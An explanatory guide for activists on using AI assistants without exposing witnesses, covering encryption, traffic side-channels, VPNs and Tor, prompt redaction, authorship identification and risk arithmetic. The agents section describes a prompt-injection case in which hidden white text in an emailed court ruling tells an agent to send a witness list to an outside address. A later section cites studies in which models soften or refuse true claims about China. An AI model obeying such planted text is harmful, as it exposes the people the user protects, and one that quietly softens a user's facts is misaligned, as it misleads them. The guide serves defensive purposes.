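Neither Ollama nor LM Studio can protect a conversation from someone with access to the unlocked computer. The activist should delete LM Studio's readable chat files after use, but encrypting the whole disk matters more, because deleted files may still be recoverable.

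The Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends FileVault on a Mac and BitLocker on Windows, but says they work only while the computer is off or before anyone has typed the password after starting it. A sleeping laptop is much easier to read, so it is safer to shut it down completely at night and before travelling. Apparently, Andrey Pivovarov's phone was broken into but attempts to break into his MacBook failed, which is a reason to do sensitive work on a laptop.

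In a raid, a temporary chat with an online service can be safer than a local model whose history the user never clears. The choice between them depends on whether the user expects a raid or a demand to the provider.

### What a network observer can work out

Unless the model runs locally, its answer crosses a network in encrypted pieces. *Whisper Leak* exploited the sizes and timing of these pieces. The attack works partly because longer words produce bigger pieces.

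OpenAI's fix, introduced in August 2025, adds random text of varying length to each piece, so "no" may take up more room than "demonstration". Microsoft later did the same, and Mistral added something similar. The padding disguises the pieces' sizes but leaves their timing largely visible, which may be why it lowered the classifier's score only modestly.

Sending several words at once can also help. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens in each piece, compared with one for most of the models tested. At a ratio of 10,000 ordinary conversations to one on the target topic, McDonald and Bar Or projected that even the most cautious setting they tested would flag about 250 Gemini conversations for each correct one. GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI, produced no false alarms in the same projection. All these results predate the fixes, so they don't describe the risk today.

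An observer has to choose a topic in advance and train a classifier on it for a particular assistant. A security service could do that for "protest" or "election", but probably not for every subject an activist might raise. Longer conversations could reveal more, though the experiments didn't include them.

Random padding doesn't remove the risk, because other techniques for speeding up answers also leave traces. One study in Schneier's collection *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* examined systems that predict several words ahead to answer faster. When the models' answers varied little, an observer could identify, more than 75 per cent of the time, which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. With more varied answers, accuracy fell to 24 per cent for one of the methods, still well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing.

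McDonald and Bar Or advise worried users to choose a provider that has added defences, use a VPN and have the answer sent all at once. Most chat apps don't offer that last option, but some programs that connect directly to a model do. Enclaves and proxies don't remove the traffic pattern by themselves, since an observer can watch traffic to Tinfoil or PayPerQ as easily as traffic to other providers.

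### Where a VPN or Tor draws attention

A VPN hides the assistant's address from the user's internet provider and the user's IP address from the assistant, but the VPN company can see both. HRF recommends Mullvad, which needs no email address, and Obscura, which splits the connection between two parties so that neither sees both the user and the destination. Proton VPN promises not to record browsing.

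Tor gives more protection than a VPN. It passes traffic through three volunteer-run computers, of which the first has the user's IP address and the last has the destination. It also packs data into units of equal size, which partly hides the pattern that *Whisper Leak* exploits. But Tor is slower, and some assistants block it or require a phone number from people who use it. Users who log in with an account tied to their identity also lose most of the benefit. Neither a VPN nor Tor hides a user completely, because researchers have used traffic patterns to recognise websites visited through both.

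Using Tor can help identify someone. In 2013 a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor to avoid an exam. The university could see that he had connected to Tor on its Wi-Fi shortly beforehand, and he confessed when the FBI questioned him. Few people on the campus network were using Tor at that hour, so investigators could find him without breaking it. The same method could identify an activist who uses Tor on a small state university's Wi-Fi to publish an unsigned statement.

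Knodel and colleagues similarly argue that if most users of a messaging app belong to one political community, merely having the app suggests a person's politics, however good its encryption is. The same could apply to a little-known private AI service, whereas a visit to Gemini looks like ordinary use, such as getting help with homework.

How suspicious a VPN looks depends on the country. In Russia, so many people use VPNs to reach blocked sites that using one reveals little about a person. Chinese police have fined people for using unapproved VPNs, and Iran banned unlicensed ones in 2024. In such places, an activist should find out what his neighbours and colleagues use before installing anything, and turn the VPN on for everyday browsing as well, so that VPN traffic doesn't appear only on the night of an arrest. Tor can connect through bridges, entry points missing from its public list,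 which are harder, but not impossible, for a censor to recognise.

### The four arrangements compared

For the draft about the arrest, a local model is the safest choice if the activist has a suitable laptop with an encrypted disk. If he has only a phone, an enclave service with an anonymous account is a reasonable second choice. A proxy is worth using mainly when he needs a leading model and has already removed the names.

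| | Ordinary account | Proxy service | Trusted execution environment | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the text | Provider | Proxy and provider | Nobody outside the enclave, unless someone breaks or alters it | Anyone who gets into the device |
| Who learns the user's identity | Provider | Proxy, from the internet address or payment; provider only if the text gives it away | Service, from the account, payment or internet address | No AI company, if the program stays offline |
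| What a legal demand could yield | Chats and account data | Text from the provider; logs and payment data from the proxy, if kept | Account data, times and text lengths; perhaps encrypted chats | Nothing from a provider; police can demand the device |
| What a seized device shows | Saved chats, if logged in | Chats saved in the browser or app | Saved chats, if police can unlock the app | Saved chats, the model and perhaps deleted files |
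| Quality | Leading models | Leading models | Large open-weight models | Small models; good for short texts |
| Money | Free or a monthly fee | Usually a fee for each use | Free with limits, or a monthly fee | Free on a suitable device |
| Skill | Very little | Some, especially to pay in bitcoin | Little to use; a lot to check the code | An evening to set up, plus disk encryption |

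## Preparing a request and checking the draft

Even a local model doesn't protect a witness if the police find the conversation on the laptop. With any model, an activist can limit the damage by removing details the task doesn't require before he sends a request. For example, if he wants a paragraph about a beating rewritten, he can leave out where it happened and who saw it.

He can work in this order:

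1. Decide what the model needs to know. It needs the events in order, the intended reader and the length, but rarely who, where or when.
2. Make a copy of the text offline and take out names, places, dates and rare details. A rare detail is anything that few people share, such as an unusual job or injury.
3. Put a label such as [PERSON A] in each gap. Keep the list of labels and real details on paper or in an encrypted file.
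4. Read the prompt as a police officer would, then send it in a temporary chat without attaching the original.
5. Move the answer to the device that holds the original, and disconnect that device from the internet.
6. Check the answer and restore only the details that are safe to publish.
7. Delete the chat and the working copies, and destroy the list once nobody needs it.

At step 4, users of services like ChatGPT can apply a test suggested by HRF and ask whether they would mind seeing the prompt in a newspaper.

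### A report of a prison beating

Suppose a dentist tells the activist what she saw at work. The people, the prison and the events are invented. His first prompt reads:

> Turn this into a formal appeal in English of about 80 words. On Thursday 12 November 2026, guards at Darvan Prison beat Emil Taran, 34, for 20 minutes because he had complained about the food. They hit him with a chair leg and refused to call a doctor. Nina Sorel, the only dentist who visits the prison, saw it from the treatment room.

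He notices the names and replaces them:

> On Thursday 12 November 2026, guards at [PRISON] beat [PERSON A], 34, for 20 minutes because he had complained about the food. They hit him with a chair leg and refused to call a doctor. [PERSON B], the only dentist who visits the prison, saw it from the treatment room.

This version still identifies the dentist. If the country has 60 prisons with one visiting dentist each, and a fifth of those dentists work on Thursdays, 12 people fit the description. The prison service can find the right one by checking where a 34-year-old man was hurt that day. The guards don't need to check, because they remember the chair leg and know who was in the treatment room.

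A version that works leaves her out:

> Turn this into a formal appeal in English of about 80 words. Keep the labels in brackets and add no facts. On [DATE], guards at [PLACE] beat [PERSON A] for [LENGTH OF TIME] after he made a complaint. They hit him with [OBJECT] and refused to call a doctor.

Anyone who reads this prompt learns that the user is writing about a beating in custody, which may be enough to get him into trouble. Once the appeal is public, they can also use it to work out what most of the labels stand for. But they can't find the dentist, because neither text mentions her.

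That protection fails if he mentions her again when he restores the details. "A witness saw the beating from the treatment room" would expose her as surely as her name. If Taran or his lawyer agrees to be the source, the appeal can rely on that account. Otherwise the activist may have to wait for a second source or leave out whatever only she could have seen.

### How much redaction helps

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often AI models could identify people from interviews after different kinds of editing. They generated 822 interviews from the public web pages of real people, removed direct identifiers and asked the models to name each speaker. Most of the models could search the web. The table gives the average success rate of 12 model set-ups on a sample of 143 interviews.

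| Further editing | Speakers identified |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Software masks names and similar items | 62.0% |
| The same, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A model finds and removes identifying phrases | 35.1% |
| False details replace the true ones | 34.2% |

After the software masked the names, at least one set-up still identified 85.3 per cent of the speakers. Descriptions of a job, a project and a period of time were often enough. The speakers all had public profiles, so the figures probably overstate the risk to a prison dentist with no website. But the police also have the prison's staff list, which wouldn't turn up in a web search.

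Replacing details with false ones worked slightly better than removing them, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details are also dangerous in a human rights report because an invented date could survive into the published version, while a label in capitals is much harder to overlook.

A local model can suggest what to remove, but an activist shouldn't rely on it. Wen and Li trained a small open-weight model to do this, and it found only about half of the text that a stronger model had marked as risky. Before training, it marked three times as much text, most of which the stronger model had not marked.

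Redacted chat logs carry the same risk as interviews. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that AI agents traced some logs to specific people by combining small clues with public information. The activist should therefore start a new chat for each case and change the labels, so that a reader can't easily link chats about the same man.

### Moving the result and deleting the rest

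An 80-word appeal is short enough to retype on the offline laptop. For a longer one, the activist can use a USB stick he keeps for this purpose. Copying and pasting between a phone and a computer may send the text through the phone maker's servers.

The finished file can also contain hidden information. DemNerds' *Cybersecurity Field Guide for Democracy Advocates* warns that documents and photos may store the author's name, the time of creation and exact coordinates. Printing to PDF often removes such data, but the guide advises against relying on this for highly sensitive material. It is safer to paste the plain text into a new document on an account that doesn't carry the activist's name, and then inspect the file's properties.

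Securely deleting the working copies is difficult. Open Briefing's *The Holistic Security Protocol for Human Rights Defenders* explains that overwriting can erase most of a hard disk but not a solid-state drive, which keeps some data in a spare area that the user can't reach. If the drive was never encrypted, physically destroying it may be the only secure way to erase the data. Encrypting the drive before saving any sensitive files to it avoids most of this problem. Deleting the working copies also doesn't remove backups, colleagues' copies or anything the provider has kept.

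Paper notes need a cross-cut shredder and a fire. Open Briefing says that authorities very commonly search the rubbish of homes and offices.

Deleting a record can be a crime once an investigation has begun or seems likely. In the United States, someone who destroys a record to obstruct a federal investigation can get up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation hasn't formally opened. Other countries have their own offences, and a repressive government may use them when it can't prove anything else. While nobody is under investigation, a group should therefore set a routine, such as deleting chats every Friday, and ask a local lawyer when the routine has to stop. After a summons or a search, members shouldn't delete anything without a lawyer's advice.

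The same caution applies to automatic deletion. DemNerds recommends setting a phone to erase itself after ten wrong passcodes, which is sensible protection against thieves, but if police trigger the erasure during a search, they may accuse the owner of destroying evidence. The group may also need its own evidence. The dentist's original account could help to convict the guards, so storing an encrypted copy with a trusted organisation abroad may be better than destroying it.

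### Phones, colleagues and arrest

Open Briefing sorts information by its value to the work and the harm it could do in the wrong hands. It suggests deleting information that has little value and could do great harm. Most chat logs fit that description once the draft is finished.

Using separate devices keeps one seizure from exposing everything. The activist can use one laptop and one assistant account for casework, and take a phone without the assistant's app to a protest. For a border crossing, DemNerds suggests carrying a basic device with only what the trip requires, or at least removing messaging and social media apps beforehand and reinstalling them later. Refusing to give a border officer a password can mean losing the device, being detained or, for a foreigner, being turned back.

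Both guides recommend full-disk encryption and a strong passcode, and Open Briefing adds that users should first check whether encryption is legal in their country. Anyone who uses face recognition should practise turning it off quickly. On an iPhone, holding the power and volume-down buttons makes the phone require the passcode, and many Android phones have a "Lockdown" option. Disappearing messages limit what police can read on a seized phone, but the recipient may have kept a screenshot.

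A careful user can still be exposed by a careless colleague. If each of five members has a one-in-ten chance of losing a phone to the police in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that the police get at least one is 41 per cent. In practice police often raid several members on the same morning, which makes the chance of losing any phone lower than 41 per cent but means that more phones are likely to be lost at once. The other four members gain nothing by redacting the dentist's account if one has pasted it in full into a chatbot.

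The group therefore needs a short agreement on which assistant members may use for which work, who may see an unredacted account, how long to keep chats and messages, and who holds the list of labels. DemNerds also advises speaking to new members individually before adding them, and approving each person who can open a sensitive document instead of sharing an open link.

The agreement should also say what happens if someone disappears. Open Briefing recommends a safety contact who expects to hear from the activist at fixed times, as often as every 30 minutes when the danger is high. If the activist misses a check-in, the contact can call the lawyer, and colleagues can remove his access to shared folders, sign his phone out of shared accounts and warn the sources. These steps don't destroy any records, but deleting his chats at that point might be an offence, and he could be the one punished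 for it.

### Why agents need stricter rules

Redacting a prompt doesn't help if an agent can open the original in the same folder.

Access Now cites the developer Simon Willison, who calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Suppose someone emails the activist a court ruling and he asks his agent to summarise it. The file contains a line in white letters on a white page, telling the agent to find the witness list and send it to a certain address. The activist can't see the line, but the agent reads it like any other text and may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and the instructions can also be hidden in a web page.

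Removing any one of the three conditions blocks this attack. An agent used for web research can run on an old laptop without private files or logged-in accounts. A local model can process case files with the internet turned off, so it can't send them. An agent that needs both the files and the internet is a bad idea for casework.

HRF similarly advises activists to treat an agent like a colleague who gets only the permissions needed for one task. It also mentions a service that runs agents in the cloud. This keeps the agents away from the files on a laptop, but a mistake in the cloud system's settings could expose whatever the user gives them. If the activist sends the agent instructions through Telegram, Telegram may be able to read them too.

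Running your own open-source agent isn't automatically safer. According to Access Now, thousands of people set up OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with very poor security settings. Activists who can't tell whether their settings are safe should use a plain chatbot instead.

### Checking facts, citations and legal terms

The assistant might return an appeal saying that [PERSON A] "suffered two broken ribs" in violation of Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even though the prompt didn't mention ribs. Broken ribs are a likely result of a beating, so a model that predicts likely words may add them despite an instruction to add no facts. If the appeal is sent with this error, the prison can publish an X-ray showing intact ribs and call the whole account a lie.

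The article is real and does forbid torture, but the activist still has to check that his country has ratified the covenant. He can underline every name, number, date, quotation and legal reference in the draft, tick off each one that matches his notes or an official text, and delete any he can't confirm. He should look up a court judgment in the court's own database rather than ask the same assistant whether it exists.

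Legal terms need a separate check because a literal translation can be wrong. In Russian law, "administrative arrest" is a punishment, usually of up to 15 days in jail. An English reader may take it for an arrest before any charge. The UN convention defines "torture" as severe pain or suffering inflicted intentionally, for a purpose such as punishment, with an official's involvement or consent. The beating of Taran may well meet that definition, but the activist should decide for himself whether to use the word.

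A group can agree on translations for the 20 or so terms it uses most and include them in its prompts. Translating the draft back into the original language can reveal a changed fact, but it won't reveal a term that the tool mistranslates in both directions. For an important document, a lawyer who reads both languages should check the terms, and can do this without seeing the names of the people in it.

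Softened criticism in a draft is easy to miss because every word may be true. "Guards beat him" can become "he sustained injuries during an incident", and "refused to call a doctor" can become "medical care was delayed". The activist should check that it is still clear in each sentence who did what to whom.

### Softer answers in some languages

Some of this softening may come from the language of the request. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, PETS privacy conference, 2025) compared seven Western models' answers to the same requests in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and in Traditional Chinese.

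Between November 2024 and January 2025, researchers asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to "tell me about" 582 censored keywords, 500 people China had detained and 65 other sensitive subjects, ten times each. They also asked about 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. Overall, the answers on sensitive subjects were more neutral in Simplified Chinese and more opinionated in Traditional Chinese. For example, ChatGPT's answer about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese described "tense relations" with the Han Chinese, while its answer in Traditional Chinese described camps and genocide.

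Ahmed and colleagues found evidence of bias in all seven models, but not on every measure. In Chinese, the difference in opinion was statistically significant for four models. They also counted any significant difference in refusals as possible evidence, although the models refused more often overall in Traditional Chinese, the opposite of what one would expect from mainland censorship. The evidence against OpenAI's GPT-4o is much stronger than the evidence against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The only two measures that showed bias in Claude's Chinese answers also showed a difference for ordinary nouns, so censorship may not be the cause.

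Asking in English for an answer in Chinese reduced the bias in most models but didn't remove it. To reduce it further, a writer who reads English can have the model draft in English first, then check the translation separately.

All seven models are now old. Researchers have run related tests on newer ones, but nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison between the two scripts. Ko's test of an Nvidia model compared the scripts, but only on Taiwan's status. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 Nature paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, compared Chinese with English. In a blind test, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3 per cent of comparisons.

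The team then repeated its tests on newer models. Team member Messing reports that all the newer models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and that they tended to be even more positive about China in Chinese. By contrast, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found no significant difference between the two languages for Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty.

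The problem extends beyond Chinese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on politics in 38 countries. Its answers in the local language favoured those in power more often where the media were less free. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested a possible cause by training an open-weight model on additional text from Chinese state-coordinated media, and its answers became more favourable to the government.

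In these studies, models answered open questions. An activist who supplies his own facts gives the model less opportunity to choose a side, and none of the studies measured how often models soften such texts. The line-by-line check is still worthwhile, because when Quelle and colleagues asked American models to write up true claims about China, the models weakened or refused some of them.

### Whether rewriting hides the writer

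An activist who publishes anonymously may hope that an assistant will disguise their writing style. *The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) tested this with software trained to recognise each writer's style. The software picked the right author from 50 candidates 81.5 per cent of the time for original blog posts, but only 15 per cent of the time after an AI model had rewritten the posts for clarity and professionalism. Correcting only the grammar reduced its accuracy much less.

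Rewriting hardly helped the journalists in the study, because each of them covered a particular subject. The software identified who wrote 71 per cent of their news articles before rewriting and 70 per cent after. An activist who is known for writing about one prison has the same problem. A writer is also easier to identify from several texts than from one. Among 20 bloggers, the software identified about half from a set of their rewritten posts.

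How well a rewrite hides its author also depends on the instruction. In *I Am No One* (2026), ordinary paraphrasing lowered a score for identifying authors from 66 to 53 out of 100. When a small open-weight model first analysed the writer's style and then rewrote the text to avoid it, the score fell to 26. A laptop can run a model of that size, so an activist doesn't have to send unsigned text to a provider.

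But the leading models have made it easier to identify people who have published a lot. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a single text, with no web search or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers, none of which had been public. It also identified the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users. Rewriting the text with AI only partly protected the writer's identity.

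Whether a model can identify someone from their writing depends mainly on how much of that writing it saw in training. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of fewer than 2 per cent of texts by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), reports that an earlier Claude model recognised her from unpublished text. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the earlier model couldn't identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

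A well-known columnist should therefore assume that a model could recognise their writing in an unsigned article, even after a rewrite. The dentist is at little risk of being recognised from a model's training data. She is at more risk from a police officer who has ten suspects and can compare the text with samples of their emails, which is closer to the test that Malik and Awan ran. A thorough rewrite could help her a lot, as long as the facts in the text don't identify her.

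Asking a chatbot who wrote an unsigned text is a risky way to test whether a model can identify its author, because it puts the text in a chat log. It is safer to have a colleague abroad ask a model how well it knows the writer's public work. Desai and colleagues found that the answer predicts whether the model can identify the person's writing.

### What the text reveals about the tool

Police may also be able to tell which company's model wrote a statement. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the right company for 98 per cent of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for at most 35 per cent of those from eight other companies. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces that models wrote from scratch. A human draft that a model has only edited is probably harder to trace to a company. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint,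 but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that measures of style were much less effective at separating edited text from human writing.

Although the company's name alone doesn't reveal the account, an investigator who knows it can ask the company which user received the text, as American agents did in the Hoehner case.

A text watermark is a deliberate mark of the same kind. At each step, a model usually has several suitable words to choose from. In a simple scheme, a secret key splits the possible words into two equal groups, again at each step, and the model slightly favours one group. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

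In 200 words of human writing, about 100 would come from the favoured group, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts. In a 50-word text, the same proportion would occur by chance about once in 60 texts, so it proves very little. Translating or thoroughly rewriting the text also weakens the mark, because it replaces the chosen words.

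Google announced in 2024 that it was marking Gemini's text with a system of this type, called SynthID. Such a mark shows that a tool probably wrote the text, but not who used it. A provider could in principle give each account its own key, which would let it trace marked text to an account, though no provider is publicly known to do so. An activist who wants to avoid a watermark can write the final version himself and use the assistant's draft only as a guide.

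## Deciding whether to use an assistant for a given task

An activist who redacts a prompt, checks the draft and deletes the working copies may save only a few minutes and still takes some risk. Organisations that advise activists disagree about when an assistant is worth using.

### The advice on offer

In *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, Delphine Halgand-Mishra, who runs a nonprofit for whistleblowers called The Signals Network, tells them to stay away from chatbots. She points out that companies train on chats by default, that courts have ordered them to produce logs, and that Yahoo once helped the Chinese government find Yahoo users. She also warns that attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's talks with a lawyer out of court, may not protect a chat log even if the whistleblower shares it with a lawyer. She recommends talking to an expert lawyer and using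 Signal instead.

Training on users' chats is the weakest of these reasons, because most providers let users turn it off. The lack of legal privilege matters more, because an employer fighting a whistleblower in court could ask for the chat log. Some people already contact The Signals Network because ChatGPT suggested it, and Halgand-Mishra worries about how much they had told ChatGPT by then.

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) urges activists to use AI, mainly because tyrants already have PR companies, design agencies and investigators, while dissident groups typically have none and so may gain more from cheap help. HRF nevertheless calls corporate AI tools "vulnerabilities for activists". The system it offers activists lets them choose between a leading model whose provider can read the prompts and an open-weight model on a sealed server. HRF expects activists to learn to make this choice,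 as they learned what to put in an email and what to put in Signal.

The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) gives advice close to Halgand-Mishra's for ordinary chatbots. In *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #2* (2025), programme director Craig Vachon told readers to assume that anything they type into a public model can be collected and linked to them. The newspaper test in HRF's toolkit follows from that assumption.

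Access Now says private assistants are the exception and argues that companies and governments should bear the burden of protecting users, since shifting it onto individuals "isn't good enough". That is fair, because one activist can't audit a provider's servers, but an activist with a statement due tonight still has to decide whether to use an assistant. Until companies change, Access Now suggests choosing open, accountable alternatives where possible.

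In *Secure prompting for the use of artificial intelligence*, from the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, Carlés accepts that chatbots are useful but advises asking for a template instead of sharing the real text. For example, an organisation can ask how to structure anonymous testimonies about domestic violence without describing any particular woman. Carlés suggests that it may be better to keep legal strategies, lists of people at risk and active complaints out of every AI system.

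### Where the advisers really disagree

None of these advisers would want an activist to paste a witness's name into ChatGPT. They disagree mainly about private tools. HRF claims that the latest open-weight models "are all any activist needs today" and compares sealed servers to Signal's. Halgand-Mishra is more cautious, referring only to "potentially safer platforms".

HRF is probably right about quality for short texts. The comparison with Signal is too generous, since researchers have broken such seals. But a blanket ban also goes too far, because Halgand-Mishra's reasons all depend on a company holding a log, and no company holds one when the model runs offline.

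The advisers also have different people in mind. A whistleblower may be one of five employees who know about a fraud, so even a vague question could identify her. She will probably report wrongdoing only once, and she may be able to wait for a lawyer. Many of HRF's activists are public opponents whose governments already know their names, and they are short of staff for their daily work. Access Now's helpline holds other people's confidential information. An activist can be in all three positions in one week, so a way of judging each task is more useful to them than advice for one type of person.

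Al-Maskati, the helpline's director, refuses to give general advice, which he compares to prescribing medicine without a scan (quoted in Kriesel, *Digital Security for Dangerous Times*). His team's preventive work with an organisation sometimes takes six or seven months. Most groups have to decide faster and with less help. According to APC, an international network that published the South Korean guide for activists, almost no organisation has a policy on generative AI, so the person using the assistant usually decides.

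### Finding the break-even risk

An assistant is worth using for a task if the benefit is greater than the expected harm:

B > p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + p₃H₃ + …

B is the time the assistant saves, minus the time spent on redaction and checking. Each p is the probability that using the assistant exposes someone by a particular route, such as a seized phone or a demand to the provider, and each H is the harm that would follow. Only added risk counts, so the chat log adds nothing if the police would find the same names in the activist's email anyway.

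The estimate of harm, H, has to include everyone the text could expose. A neighbour who saw an arrest, for example, doesn't benefit from the time the assistant saves and may not know that the log mentions him, so a year in prison for him should count for at least as much as a year for the activist.

To compare the benefit with the harm, a group needs to measure both in the same unit, such as hours. A year has 8,760 hours, which the group could round up to 10,000 hours of harm for each year in prison. This treats an hour in prison as only slightly worse than an hour of work, which favours using the assistant, so many groups will want a higher figure. The benefit can also include a lower risk of prison. If sending an appeal a day sooner lowers a colleague's chance of a two-year sentence by 1 in 1,000, sending it sooner is worth 20 hours.

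Nobody knows the probabilities, but the activist can calculate how high their total would have to be for the harm to equal the benefit:

break-even probability = B ÷ H

If the routes lead to different harms, he can use the worst one for H to be cautious. He then has to judge whether the real risk is plausibly lower than the break-even risk. A guess about a security service could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it is sensible to go ahead only if the guessed risk is at least ten times below break-even.

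### Guessing the real risk

Published figures allow a rough estimate of the risk that a company will disclose a user's content to a government. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 84 accounts whose content the company disclosed in the second half of 2025, or about one in ten million weekly users. At that rate, the risk over a year is one in five million. If an activist is 500 times as likely to be a target as the average user, his risk is one in 10,000, though the 500 is a guess. One demand can also cover several people; the two content requests in Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same months covered eight accounts.

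A user's risk can depend more on the country they live in than on the company that runs the assistant. Human Constanta's *From Streets to Screens* (2025) cites more than 3,476 criminal cases over online activity in Belarus since 2020. That is roughly one case for every 2,600 of the country's approximately nine million residents, most of whom presumably never post about politics.

The worked cases below use these invented risks. The saved chat lasts a year, and the activist closes the temporary chat before leaving his desk.

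| Route | Foreign provider, saved chat | Foreign provider, temporary chat | Domestic provider, temporary chat | Local model, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seized device | 1 in 500 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Demand to the provider | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | None |
| Leak or intermediary | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Total | About 1 in 450 | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 |

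The domestic provider's figure is high because local law may require it to store chats and give the police access to them. The local model's figure is low because the encrypted laptop it runs on already holds the original documents, so police who get into the laptop will nearly always find those too.

### Three tasks with invented numbers

In this table, "exposure" means that the police identify the people at risk, and the harm is in hours.

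| Task and tool | Hours saved | Harm | Break-even | Guessed risk of exposure | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement, foreign provider, saved chat | 2 | 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 450 | Yes |
| Unsigned statement, foreign provider, temporary chat | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,000 | No |
| Unsigned statement, local model | 1.5 | 20,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 200,000 | Yes |
| Donor report with names, foreign provider, saved chat | 10 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 450 | No |
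| Donor report with labels, foreign provider, temporary chat | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 125,000 | Yes |
| Donor report with labels, domestic provider, temporary chat | 9 | 50,000 | 1 in 5,600 | 1 in 2,000 | No |
| Testimony, foreign provider, temporary chat | 60 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 6,000 | No, too close |
| Testimony, local model | 40 | 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 200,000 | Yes, if the witnesses agree |

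**Translating a published statement.** A group's spokesperson wants an English version of a signed statement the group has already published. Anyone who reads her chat log would learn only that she translated her group's words, and she might face another day of questioning for it. She can therefore use almost any assistant, including a domestic one if it will translate the text.

If the statement is unsigned and its author could get two years in prison, saving the same two hours is no longer worth the risk, even in a temporary chat. The police could trace the published English wording to the account that received it. A local model would still be worth using because the draft is already on her laptop. Someone abroad could also do the work. For example, a friend in Berlin with no relatives back home could translate the statement with an ordinary account, as long as the spokesperson can send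 him the text safely.

Suppose using an assistant to draft a donor report would save ten hours. The report names five local partners, and a law against foreign funding could send each of them to prison for a year. One leak would expose all five, so at 10,000 hours per person, the harm would be 50,000 hours. If the chat is saved, the expected harm is about 110 hours, compared with the ten hours saved.

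The group then spends an hour replacing the partners' names with labels and uses a temporary chat. Suppose someone who got the text could still identify the partners one time in 20, perhaps because only one clinic in the region treats burns. The risk of exposure then falls to about 1 in 125,000, which is low enough.

That result depends on careful redaction. If the partners were as easy to identify as Wen and Li's speakers were after software had masked the names (62 per cent), the risk would be about 1 in 10,000, which is more than half the break-even level. In that case, the group should write the report itself or use a local model.

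A group can leave its partners' names in and use an ordinary account if foreign funding is legal in its country and the partners are listed on its website. If the assistant's provider is based in the repressive country, even replacing the names with labels isn't enough protection.

**Summarising witness testimony.** A volunteer has 40 interviews about police beatings and would need 80 hours to read and index them. An assistant would save 60 of those hours. If the interviews reached the police, five witnesses might each go to prison for two years, a total of roughly 100,000 hours of harm.

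A temporary chat with a foreign provider has an expected harm of about 16 hours, so the basic formula supports using it. It fails the test only because the guessed risk is more than a quarter of the break-even risk. If the group gives ten times the weight to harm to people who haven't consented, the expected harm rises to 160 hours and the basic formula no longer supports using it either.

The local model saves less time because the volunteer has to check more of its work, but it adds very little risk if it runs offline on the encrypted laptop that already holds the interviews. A group without a suitable laptop might consider a sealed server, though these are harder to use in some countries. The Human Rights Foundation reports, for example, that China's internet regulator had Maple removed from Apple's Chinese App Store.

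If all the witnesses and their close relatives have left the country, a leak might lead to harassment abroad instead of prison. If that harm is put at 5,000 hours, the break-even chance of a leak rises to about 1 in 83, and the risk from a temporary chat is well below that. The volunteer should still ask the witnesses first, because only they know who they have left behind.

### A trusted person instead

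A friend who reads the interviews can notice that a detail is dangerous and warn the group if something goes wrong. But the police can arrest a friend or make her work for them. Meduza's *They bought it* (2022) describes how Moscow authorities searched the home of Vsevolod Osipov, a 19-year-old member of the Libertarian Party, in May 2021 and arrested him over a rally. At the station he recognised an officer who had infiltrated the party and who wanted him to do the same. Osipov agreed, and later became a double agent.

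A long record of opposition doesn't guarantee that a person is safe to trust either. *Queens Man Pleads Guilty To Participating In A Conspiracy*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the case of Yuanjun Tang, a dissident once imprisoned in China who led a pro-democracy nonprofit in New York. From at least 2018 until June 2023, he reported on fellow activists to Chinese intelligence. He also helped intelligence officers infiltrate an encrypted group chat that many of the activists used.

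These cases show that this happens, but not how often. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an outside analyst already works for the police or that the police will make her talk within a year. The expected harm to the witnesses is then 1,000 hours, far more than with any foreign assistant in the table. Even at 1 in 1,000 it is 100 hours, and the group should add the analyst's own risk of prison. These figures may be too high, because she might remember only a few names, whereas a log contains all of them.

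The safest helper is someone who already knows the confidential information. For example, an interviewer who has time can summarise her own interviews without adding to the number of people the police could question. Almost any friend can help with a statement that is already public.

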